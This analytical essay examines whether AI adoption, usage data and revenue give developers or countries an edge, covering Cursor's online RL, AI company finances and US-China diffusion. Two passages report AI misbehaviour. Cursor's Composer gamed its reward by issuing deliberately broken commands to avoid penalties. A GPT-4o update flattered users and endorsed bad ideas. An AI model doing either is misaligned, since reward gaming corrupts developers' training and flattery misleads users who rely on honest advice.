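So far, older industries offer better evidence than AI does. In *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), Chiou and Tucker found little sign that search results became less accurate when search engines kept users' data for less time. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), Bajari and colleagues found that Amazon's sales forecasts improved as a product's sales history grew, with diminishing returns, but did not improve much as Amazon added more products. Neither study involves language models, but both examine companies with enormous amounts of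 data.

### What Cursor and OpenAI learned from users

The best case for a data loop in AI comes from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models. Its Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion with one key or ignores it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025), the company explains that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and that it trains the model directly on the responses. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing scores zero. The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%, because at that point

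$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = 0$$

Cursor could release a new version of Tab and collect data for the next within about two hours. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them, so they accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which programmers value but which doesn't make it better at writing code.

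Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its model for longer programming jobs, and could release an improved version every five hours. In a test on users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by about 2%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by about 3%. Composer also learned to exploit loopholes. For example, it issued a deliberately broken command when it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding such attempts instead of penalising them.

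Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor's excellent usage data could supplement the pretraining that Moonshot had paid for, but not replace it.

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 was worse, although ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. An update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter people and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. A trial with a small number of users had looked positive. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

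More users would not have prevented the mistake. Random error in an approval rate falls from about half a percentage point with 10,000 ratings to about 0.02 points with ten million. But if people approve of flattery three points more often than it deserves, more ratings won't reduce that bias. A programmer's response is a better signal because bad code soon causes visible trouble, while someone who gets bad advice may never find out.

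### The data developers can't use

The customers who pay the most usually provide the least training data. About $13.1 billion of Anthropic's first-half revenue, roughly 80%, came from business customers who pay by usage, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI promise by default not to train on such customers' data. Anthropic also sells through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, which brought in 47% of its revenue in 2025, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), a Bulgarian article based on Reuters reporting.

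Customers may object even to a developer storing their data. The newsletter thezvi mentions data retention issues with Anthropic's Fable models when it discusses the company's difficult third quarter.

Developers have more freedom to train on consumers' conversations, within limits. In 2025 Anthropic asked Claude's consumer users whether it could train on their conversations, and said it would keep the data of those who agreed for up to five years. European privacy law requires a legal basis for using personal data and lets people object. When Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, OpenAI responded partly by letting Europeans keep their conversations out of training.

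OpenAI has far more consumer data than Anthropic. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that about 100 million people, or 8.5% of weekly users, pay for ChatGPT, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. But most logs have no label showing whether the answer was good. A user who leaves after an answer may have found it perfect or useless. Having an expert spend half an hour checking a log would cost about $25 per log at the wage assumed earlier. A model can grade the logs for much less, but the developer then learns from the model's judgement instead of the users'.

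Usage can still guide a developer that never trains on customers' text. Complaints, cancelled subscriptions and counts of common tasks show which training environments to build and which experts to hire. This information helps the developer spend its budget well and is harder for a rival to copy than the model's answers.

Anthropic's sales overtook OpenAI's in 2026, partly because of Anthropic's coding tool. This suggests that the number of users alone doesn't decide who builds the best model, since OpenAI had the advantage in users after 2022. Usage data have the best labels in coding, so wider use may still help developers improve their models there. But we can't tell from the revenue figures whether this happened or whether Anthropic built a better model in other ways.

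### How Anthropic's customers came to pay for its research

The financial effect of wider use is easier to trace because Anthropic has published its accounts. The table uses figures from its prospectus, as compiled by Tom's Hardware. The dollar amounts in the third row and the percentages in the last row are calculated from those figures.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
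| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Left after serving customers (serving margin) | $0.14 billion (12%) | $13.9 billion (85%) |
| Left after serving, partner fees and marketing | $0.02 billion (2%) | $10.8 billion (66%) |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Share of that compute the remaining money could cover | 2% | 181% |

In early 2025 Anthropic's customers paid for almost none of its development compute. A year later, the money left after serving and marketing could have paid for that compute nearly twice. That money also had to cover salaries and other costs, so the company made an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, despite an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

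Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic buys most of its compute long in advance, so its bill did not change when demand jumped, and it could use the same chips for more paid work or for higher-priced work. According to Rijo, Anthropic also reports that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

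But Anthropic ordered that capacity 12 to 18 months earlier, before customers were spending enough to pay for it, so investors took the risk. Its $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 was almost twice its revenue for all of 2025.

Anthropic hardly needed to spend its investors' money. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, according to thezvi. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, report that it earned more than $1 billion in interest in half a year. The cash helps Anthropic secure compute even before it is spent, because it reassures suppliers that the company can pay for capacity that will take years to arrive.

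Growing revenue then attracted more capital. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the November share sale raised a record $81.3 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) also reports a private sale of $26 billion in shares to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Anthropic may not receive the full amount, because existing shareholders may have sold some of the shares.

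All six companies supply Anthropic or make parts for its suppliers. Some of the money will return to them as payment for chips and data centres, so the investment is a weaker sign of confidence than the same sum from a pension fund.

### OpenAI's users pay for less of its compute

OpenAI has many more users than Anthropic and much less money left after serving them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
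| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | about 50% |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 15% | −109% |
| Revenue left after serving costs | 85% (first half of 2026, estimate) | 39% (first quarter of 2026) |

Anthropic's figures come from its filings and OpenAI's from press reports of documents it gave investors, so Anthropic's are more reliable. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, Anthropic counts all sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. The gap between 85% and 66% in Anthropic's accounts covers partner fees and marketing. If all of it were partner fees and the proportion stayed the same in the third quarter, Anthropic's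 revenue counted OpenAI's way would be about $13.7 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI's.

龙 (2026), in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, reports first-quarter figures from The Information. OpenAI had $5.7 billion in revenue and spent $3.5 billion, mostly on inference, which left $2.2 billion towards its $8.6 billion of research and development. Customers therefore paid for about a quarter of it, and investors paid for the rest.

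OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, puts the total loss for 2025 at about $38.5 billion. This is higher than TechSpot's $21 billion because it includes items beyond the cost of running the business.

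Despite these losses, OpenAI plans to buy more compute. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, the company raised the planned total between February and July. According to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), a Reuters report, the company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, up from the $25 billion expected in June, and $40 billion in 2027. It expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027.

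A developer can therefore buy frontier amounts of compute without the revenue to pay for it, provided investors believe the revenue will come. Google can also fund its models from its advertising business. Adoption is one of several sources of money, and for OpenAI it has so far brought in less than investors have.

How much wider use helps a developer depends on how much revenue each user brings in. In August, advertising in ChatGPT was on track for $1 billion a year, or less than a dollar for each of its nearly 1.2 billion users. Developers of open-weight models get even less from wide use, because a customer that runs Moonshot's Kimi on its own chips doesn't pay Moonshot for tokens or send it usage data.

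### Bills that don't depend on usage

Anthropic's plan works only if its revenue keeps growing. Its amended prospectus lists commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that this total excludes another $150–175 billion of possible payments, because the agreements covering them have no fixed amount.

Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. It must pay Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 and Google about $121.3 billion, whether or not it uses the computers.

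About $213.8 billion of the total, or 24%, is in agreements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions, according to *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), a note by the investment firm AdValorem. The largest of these agreements is probably the deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic expects to incur about $447.5 billion in bills before the end of 2030, of which about $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. The remaining $378 billion works out to roughly $116 billion a year over the following three and a quarter years. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate.

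If each dollar of compute keeps bringing in $1.71, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $200 billion a year in revenue to support that much compute, nearly three times its current pace. Understanding AI (2026) likewise concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions. Reaching $200 billion in three years would take growth of about 43% a year. Anthropic grew by more than that in the third quarter alone, so the target is ambitious but not absurd. If revenue stayed at its current pace, compute bills would exceed it, and Anthropic would have to draw on its cash, cancel contracts or resell capacity.

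In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about $1 for every $80 it has now promised to spend. Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has begun to offer businesses cheaper tokens in return for non-cancellable contracts with minimum spending. Five customers provided roughly a quarter of its revenue, or about $8 billion, in the first nine months of the year, so losing even one would noticeably reduce its revenue.

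So far customers have mostly stayed and spent more. By the end of September, over 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months, up from about 1,500 at the end of 2025. But nearly all of that history comes from a period of extraordinary growth, so it is weak evidence of what customers will do in a recession or when a rival has a clearly better model.

### Why growth slowed

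Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Percentage growth naturally falls as a company gets bigger, but the amount added also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. That is a gain of 23% in three months, so growth may have slowed further.

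There are at least three explanations, and they imply different things about the next model. According to the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic's models were weaker than rivals' during the summer, as many users disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by GPT-6 Astra. On this view, customers follow the best model. The newsletter expected growth to recover after Opus 5.5 came out in September. Understanding AI suggests that demand for Anthropic's products, including its programming tool Claude Code, may be nearing saturation. If so, a better model might add less revenue than earlier ones did.

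The other explanation is the shortage of chips. If Anthropic had no spare capacity, its revenue could grow only as fast as it found chips. The $5.0 billion it spent on short-term compute fits this explanation, since a company with idle chips would not pay extra for more. But some of that compute may have gone to research, so the spending doesn't prove that customers were waiting for capacity.

Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.71 in the same quarter. The higher price of short-term compute would explain the whole decline if it costs about 55% more than long-term compute and Anthropic bought almost none of it in the second quarter. The decline therefore need not mean that Anthropic used its chips less well. Anthropic does not give the price difference, but The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that the company expects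 to use more short-term compute in the near term.

### Would the margins survive without a shortage?

An 85% serving margin is unusually high for a business whose rivals sell similar products, and the chip shortage probably helps sustain it. A developer with more customers than capacity has little reason to cut prices and can reserve its chips for the work that pays best. Margins could shrink once new data centres open. Anthropic warns that this may happen as hardware arrives before the revenue it is meant to support.

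Suppose Ash earns $1.00, pays 15 cents for inference and 19 cents for partner fees and marketing, and has 66 cents left, as Anthropic did. Competition then halves Ash's prices. If usage and the cost of inference don't change, and partner fees and marketing fall in proportion to revenue, Ash earns 50 cents, pays 15 cents for inference and 9.5 cents for fees and marketing, and keeps 25.5 cents. Its serving margin is still high at 70%, but the money left for research has fallen by 61%. Usage would have to grow 2.6-fold to restore that money, and Ash would need more chips to serve it.

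Lower costs can partly make up for lower prices. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 reduced the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency, without reducing its margins. A developer that halves both its price and its inference cost keeps the same percentage of revenue after paying for inference, but it needs twice the usage to earn the same amount.

Price reductions and contractual discounts cut Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or about a tenth. In October, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra for high-volume work such as processing invoices, at half the price of two other models in its range. Cheap open-weight models also limit what Anthropic can charge for tasks that any good model can do, and many businesses are moving routine work to them.

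Anthropic's strong margins might therefore last as long as it stays near the frontier and chips stay scarce. Its lenders see some risk. According to thezvi, its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade.

### What a lead in adoption can buy

Wider use helps a developer build its next model far more through revenue than through usage data. A developer can spend revenue from any customer, including those who forbid it to train on their data. It can use that revenue to buy expert-written tasks and the chips to train on them, whereas usage data can't be exchanged for chips. Usage data has produced measurable gains where users' actions show whether an answer worked, as in Cursor. But those gains were a few percentage points on measures of behaviour, and they built on a model whose training somebody had already paid for.

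Money helps mainly by buying compute, so it has the same diminishing returns. At the slope Mertens and colleagues found, a developer that can afford three times its rival's compute would score 59% where the rival scores 50%. The richer developer still has to hire people who can use the chips well.

The companies with the most paying customers are signing contracts for far more compute than their current revenue could support. If adoption were replacing compute as a source of advantage, they could buy less. Some of the new compute will serve customers, but Anthropic was already using most of its compute for its own work.

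The deal between Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is the most direct example of customers bringing in compute. Anthropic had enough demand from paying customers to fill a data centre that SpaceXAI could not use, and agreed to rent the capacity for about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all of it.

Adoption by itself is a shaky advantage because customers can leave in weeks, and one summer of weaker models may have slowed Anthropic's growth. But a developer can turn a temporary lead in sales into a longer lead in compute by signing chip contracts, which last for years and keep capacity from rivals while supply is short. If chips become plentiful before revenue catches up, however, Anthropic will be paying old prices for computers that its competitors can rent for less.

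## Can faster adoption outweigh better models?

A developer gains from wide use only when somebody pays for it, but a country can gain even from a model built abroad, because its hospitals, factories and armed forces can become more productive. If an American company switches from Claude to a cheaper Chinese model, the company saves money and Anthropic loses revenue, but the American economy may still gain overall. Adoption could therefore make a country more powerful even if it gives no developer a lasting lead.

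Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-known case that faster adoption can outweigh better models. He argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread new technology throughout their economies, whether or not they had invented it.

### How the United States overtook Britain

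Ding's theory covers general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers. These keep improving, have uses in nearly every industry and make other inventions more valuable. In the rival "leading sector" theory, a country rises by dominating a few fast-growing new industries and earning near-monopoly profits from them.

The two theories give different answers for 1870 to 1914. Britain began the period ahead of Germany and the United States in output per person. Germany led the most celebrated new industry, chemicals, so the leading-sector theory points to Germany as the next leader. But the United States overtook Britain. On the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, American output per person rose from 77% of Britain's in 1870 to 108% in 1913. It grew by about 1.8% a year and Britain's by about 1.0%, a difference of less than one percentage point a year over four decades.

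Ding credits machine tools, which cut and shape metal, and the "American system of manufactures", in which specialised machines make parts so uniform that they are interchangeable. The machine tool industry was modest, but every industry that worked metal could use its products. In 1862, the Rhode Island firm Brown & Sharpe built a gunmaker a milling machine to cut the spiral grooves in drills. Makers of tools, locks and sewing machines soon bought it too, and bicycle and car factories later used the same methods. Even in chemicals, where German scientists were ahead, the Americans gained more by using basic chemical processes across many industries.

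Ding attributes the faster spread in the United States to how widely people there had engineering skills. A few inventors can start an industry, but thousands of factories each need someone who can choose, adapt and maintain machines. From 1862 the federal government gave states land to fund colleges that taught practical subjects, including engineering. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he adds that such training also helps the makers of a technology and the industries that use it share information, so that they develop in step.

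Japan's experience in the 1980s supports the same point. It led in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry, and many American commentators expected it to overtake the United States. Ding found that productivity in the Japanese industries that made computers and communications equipment kept pace with their American counterparts, but that Japan fell far behind in the industries that used this equipment heavily.

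Ding applies the theory to AI by comparing it with electric cars. Advances in AI improve electric cars, for example by predicting when parts will fail, but advances in electric cars don't improve AI. He therefore thinks China's lead in electric cars will do less for its long-term growth than its adoption of AI.

Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China, although people often use his theory to argue that China will win. The United States has more computer scientists and AI specialists spread through its economy, and he thinks China's return to party-led development will make it worse at spreading AI. Thousands of small firms have to find their own uses for a general-purpose technology, which a government can't order the way it can order a high-speed railway. Ding also thinks Washington worries too much about stopping inventions from leaking to China and should spend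 more effort on adoption at home.

### Objections to the theory

Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed Ding's book in the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, to which Ding replied. Drezner's main complaint is that the theory works only in hindsight, because people can't tell which technologies to spread unless they can tell early on which will be general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can estimate this in advance, for instance by counting the different fields in which patents mention a technology. The objection now has less force for AI, because programmers, customer service teams and weapons designers already use it.

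Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise an objection that is harder to answer. They argue that Ding's theory tends to identify good institutions by their results, which makes it hard to predict which schools and training systems will spread a technology well. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify the right design. In Britain's industrial revolution, workers learned mechanics at night lectures, while in the computer age they took formal degrees. Nobody yet knows the equivalent for AI, which many people learn to use without taking a course. If a general-purpose technology can teach its own users, broad engineering skill may matter less than it did for machine tools.

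Another reviewer, David Kang, argues that Japan failed mainly because it was too small. China has about four times the American population, so it could match the US economy with a quarter of America's output per person. Ding replies that power depends on both the size and the efficiency of an economy, and that China has further to go than Japan had at its peak, with a GDP about 65% of America's compared with Japan's 71% in the early 1990s. But after adjusting for China's lower prices, its economy is already larger than America's. Kang's point about size therefore still stands, and it means that China could gain a lot of total power from a modest rise in efficiency.

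Ding also claims less than many of the people who cite him. In a podcast from the think tank ECIPE (2025), he says that his book examines how technology would have raised Britain's productivity if it was the driving force, and that he isn't trying to explain everything behind Britain's rise. Ding (2023) told the Senate's intelligence committee that his evidence applies mainly to long-run economic growth and less to other ways AI could affect national security. His cases cover decades, so they don't show what a country could do if it had a better hacking tool for six months.

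### Adoption at the pace of organisations

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will also take decades to transform the economy. They are expanding the essay into a book planned for 2027, according to their newsletter of the same name.

They divide the process into stages. The first is invention, and the example in Narayanan's slides is the language model. The second is innovation, in which companies turn the invention into a product, and his example is the AI code editor. Early adopters then use the product, for example to build simple apps for themselves, and finally people and organisations adapt to it. Each stage needs its own evidence. Benchmarks measure progress in methods, trials show whether a product helps people work better, surveys track early use, and economic statistics show adaptation.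 A rising benchmark score is therefore evidence only about the first stage.

Adoption is slow because organisations have to change the way they work. When American factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, many owners put one large motor where the engine had been and gained little. Productivity rose much more after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took decades. A hospital or bank that adopts AI has to decide who checks its output, who is responsible for mistakes and which records it may see.

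Narayanan's figures show how widespread but shallow use can be. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range are a quarter of the share of hours, so the estimate amounts to

$$\text{productivity gain} = \text{share of hours} \times 25\%$$

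If AI assisted 20% of work hours and still made those hours 25% more productive, overall productivity would rise 5%. On this estimate, more use would raise productivity much more than a slightly better model would. But the 25% is an assumed average for assisted hours, and it would change if models took over whole jobs instead of helping with parts of them.

That possibility is the main weakness in the argument. The essayist oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but replies that this doesn't make AI the same kind of technology as earlier ones. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is different because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own spread by copying itself. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around it, an AI agent can read a company's manuals, use its existing software and write the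 programs that connect the two, so the company may have less to reorganise. The company would still need to decide what the agent may do without permission, and a bank might take years to trust an agent with payments.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines the essay's further claim that the pace of deployment will also limit how fast AI itself improves. It explains the reasoning: the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles complex professional work, so developers can keep raising test scores without learning much about real jobs. So far, models have improved much faster than companies have adopted them, but deployment might still limit progress on skills that nobody has written a good test for.

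### What American firms have gained so far

The Census Bureau asks American firms every few weeks whether they use AI. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. In late 2025, the Bureau widened the question from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function. Both figures come from the new question, so the rise is real, but comparing them with the much lower earlier results would make adoption appear to jump suddenly.

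If the share of American firms using AI kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach half in about 2031. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so a straight-line projection may underestimate adoption. The survey counts a firm that uses AI once a fortnight the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. A country could still become richer without its companies reporting extra profit, because competition can force them to pass their savings on to customers. Companies also spend on AI before they get much of the benefit, as they did with factory motors.

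Programming shows more clearly where the gains disappear, because programmers adopted AI earliest and their work leaves detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise in proportion.

A simple formula shows how this could happen. Suppose coding takes a share $s$ of the work needed for a release, and AI makes coding $k$ times as fast. If the other work takes as long as before, releases speed up by a factor of

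$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

With $k = 2.8$, releases come 1.3 times as fast if coding is about 36% of the work. Even if coding took no time, releases would come only 1.56 times as fast, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and test it. The limit might be higher, since coding activity isn't the same as speed and 180% was the largest increase the researchers found. But a better coding model would do little for this company until the company changed the other 64% of its work.

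The download results are the most discouraging, because a release that nobody uses adds nothing to the economy. They also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adaptation is slower than early use.

### How China and the United States promote adoption

Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-level ability, according to congressional testimony by Chan (2026). Their main programme, AI Plus, covers factories, services, public administration and daily life. The State Council, China's cabinet, set its targets in August 2025. The consultancy BCG (2026) reports that the targets are for AI-enabled devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

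These targets measure how widely people have AI, so a new phone with a built-in assistant could count towards them even if its owner never used the assistant for work. Victor Seow, a historian in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, warns that systems that look coherent from a distance are often uneven, and that governments tend to overstate their success. A numerical target gives local officials another reason to overstate theirs. Ding would also expect such a target to work better for government offices and state companies than for small private firms.

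China's open-weight models may reduce that problem, because a small company can download one and adapt it without waiting for an official programme. They are also cheap. BCG puts the price of Kimi K2.6, the top Chinese model in May 2026, at $1.71 per million tokens, compared with $11.25 for GPT-5.5. Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads in late 2025. But a download doesn't show that anyone used the model, and Anthropic argues that companies still adopt Chinese open-weight models less than the best closed ones.

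Factory figures are easier to interpret. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, but it still had about half as many robots per worker as the United States. BCG expects China to overtake the United States on robots per worker by 2030 at current growth rates. Most of these robots follow fixed instructions, so the figures measure automation more than AI. But AI should be easier to add to a factory that already has robots and engineers to maintain them.

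It is less clear whether China is ahead in ordinary business use. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that surveys contradict each other. In a July 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones, but a slightly larger share of American organisations had fully implemented it. A McKinsey survey in March 2025 found similar use in North America and Greater China. A company that has bought a chatbot subscription and one that has automated its invoices can both say they use AI, so these surveys can't show which country is gaining more from it.

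Token counts strongly favour China, but they are an imperfect measure of how much a country gets done with AI. BCG cites a projection that China, with about 17% of the world's people, would process over half of the world's tokens in the second quarter of 2026. China has a small share of the world's AI chips, so if the projection is roughly right, its average token must take far less compute to produce, probably because it comes from a smaller model. The count may also leave out the tokens that American developers generate for their own research. A country that uses small models for a billion simple requests isn't necessarily getting more done than one that uses large models to write software.

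Public attitudes probably help China adopt AI. More than 85% of Chinese people say that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with less than 45% of Americans. This makes it easier for Chinese employers and hospitals to introduce AI, although enthusiasm doesn't give people the skills that Ding considers essential.

American officials talk more about beating China. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* quotes Interior Secretary Doug Burgum as saying the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". But official policy also promotes adoption. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called slow adoption a bottleneck, especially in large established organisations, and proposed places where companies could test AI under relaxed rules. An executive order that month told the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of American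 chips, models, cloud services and software.

These aims can conflict. According to BCG, Anthropic released a version of its Mythos model with built-in safeguards in June 2026, and days later the government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. As a result, Anthropic had to suspend the model for every customer. Foreign governments that had been considering American AI could see that Washington might suddenly cut off their access.

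China is in a strong position to sell them an alternative. It is the main trading partner of 78 countries in the Global South, and it built, financed or operates more than a third of Africa's commercial ports. A country that already relies on Chinese loans and infrastructure may find it easy to add Chinese data centres. China's own chip shortage limits this, since its developers can't use the chips it exports. And a country that only downloads a Chinese model can run it on American chips and keep it if relations with Beijing worsen, so a free model gives China much less leverage than a data centre run by Chinese engineers.

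### The case for a frontier lead

Anthropic's paper on 2028 ranks model capability above adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability. It argues in part that military and cyber uses spread far faster than economic ones. A government doesn't have to retrain a million workers to use a model that finds weaknesses in software. Anthropic expects a state to deploy a new ability in autonomous targeting or hacking "in weeks, not years". If a Chinese developer had built something like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had the same tool.

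Anthropic's best evidence comes from the web browser Firefox. With access to Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. An attacker with the same ability would find those bugs before the developers did.

But the Firefox case is also an example of adoption. Anthropic built the model, and Firefox's users became safer because its developers could get access to Mythos and had a process for acting on what it found. A leading country protects itself only if the people who run its hospitals, banks and power stations install the fixes. Suppose the number of unprotected systems halves every $h$ months after the leader finds a weakness, and a rival gets the same ability $L$ months later. The share still exposed by then is

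$$2^{-L/h}$$

If a country has a six-month lead and the number of exposed systems halves every three months, a quarter of them are still exposed when the rival catches up. An 18-month lead would leave under 2%. Installing fixes twice as fast would help as much as doubling the lead, and may be easier than getting another six months ahead.

Adoption helps a country much less in defending against attacks. An intelligence agency with the best model needs to find only one unknown weakness in an important system, no matter how many of its rival's companies use AI for office work. A large technical lead could therefore give a country an advantage that no amount of ordinary adoption would match.

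Anthropic also argues that advanced models will speed up research in chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI will become a lead in other technologies. This is plausible for designing software and chips, but many experiments still depend on laboratories, factories and years of testing. The country that discovers a better material also has to manufacture it, and China's strength in manufacturing could let it benefit from an American discovery once it is published.

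Even Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the frontier, concedes that faster Chinese adoption, combined with cheap exports, could outweigh weaker models. In its worse scenario for 2028, Chinese models are slightly weaker than American ones, but China uses them more effectively in its economy and armed forces. It therefore proposes faster adoption by democracies as well as tighter chip controls.

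Dan Wang also favours the United States, but his argument in Freedom Frequency is about which country will stay ahead in AI. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States, and has 39 nuclear plants under construction. Wang thinks that if China could solve its shortage of computing power, it would have almost every other advantage, including better coordination in spreading AI through its economy.

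Wang now doubts that it will, because he expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. American developers earn more, which lets them hire many of the best researchers, including Chinese ones who also want access to more compute. Chinese entrepreneurs worry that the state could turn on them as it did on Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, in 2020, while American businesses are still eager to find new ways to use AI. This last point is about adoption, so part of Wang's case for the United States agrees with Ding's.

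### What a short lag means for a fast adopter

If a follower can match the leader's model within months, a country that adopts quickly may lose little by starting with the weaker one. Abiri (2025) uses a similar point in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* to argue against giving up safety rules for speed. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and concludes that a lead gained through deregulation would soon vanish. This conclusion holds better for any one ability than for the lead as a whole, because the leader usually has new abilities by the time the follower matches today's.

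How much the lag matters depends on how long a country takes to put a new model to use. Suppose the leading country needs $D_1$ months to get from a model's release to widespread use. The follower gets an equivalent model $L$ months later and needs $D_2$ months to spread it. The follower reaches widespread use first if

$$L + D_2 < D_1$$

The table uses invented adoption times for three kinds of use. It shows each with a lag of six months, which is close to the recent lag, and with a lag of 18 months, the midpoint of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure.

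| Use of AI | Leader's adoption time | Follower's adoption time | Result with a 6-month lag | Result with an 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in a rival's software | 1 month | 2 weeks | Leader first by 5.5 months | Leader first by 17.5 months |
| Coding tools in software companies | 12 months | 9 months | Leader first by 3 months | Leader first by 15 months |
| Redesigned factories | 60 months | 40 months | Follower first by 14 months | Follower first by 2 months |

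In hacking, the follower can't make up even a short lag by adopting AI faster, because adoption already takes almost no time. In factories, where adoption is slower, it could win even with models that are a year and a half old. A longer American lead would therefore help most where AI spreads fastest, and would do little in the industries where most of the adoption is still to come.

The factory's head start doesn't disappear when a better model comes out. Once a company has connected its machines, cleaned up its records and trained its staff, it can switch to a new model fairly quickly. A company in the leading country that hasn't done this work can buy the better model today but can't use it yet.

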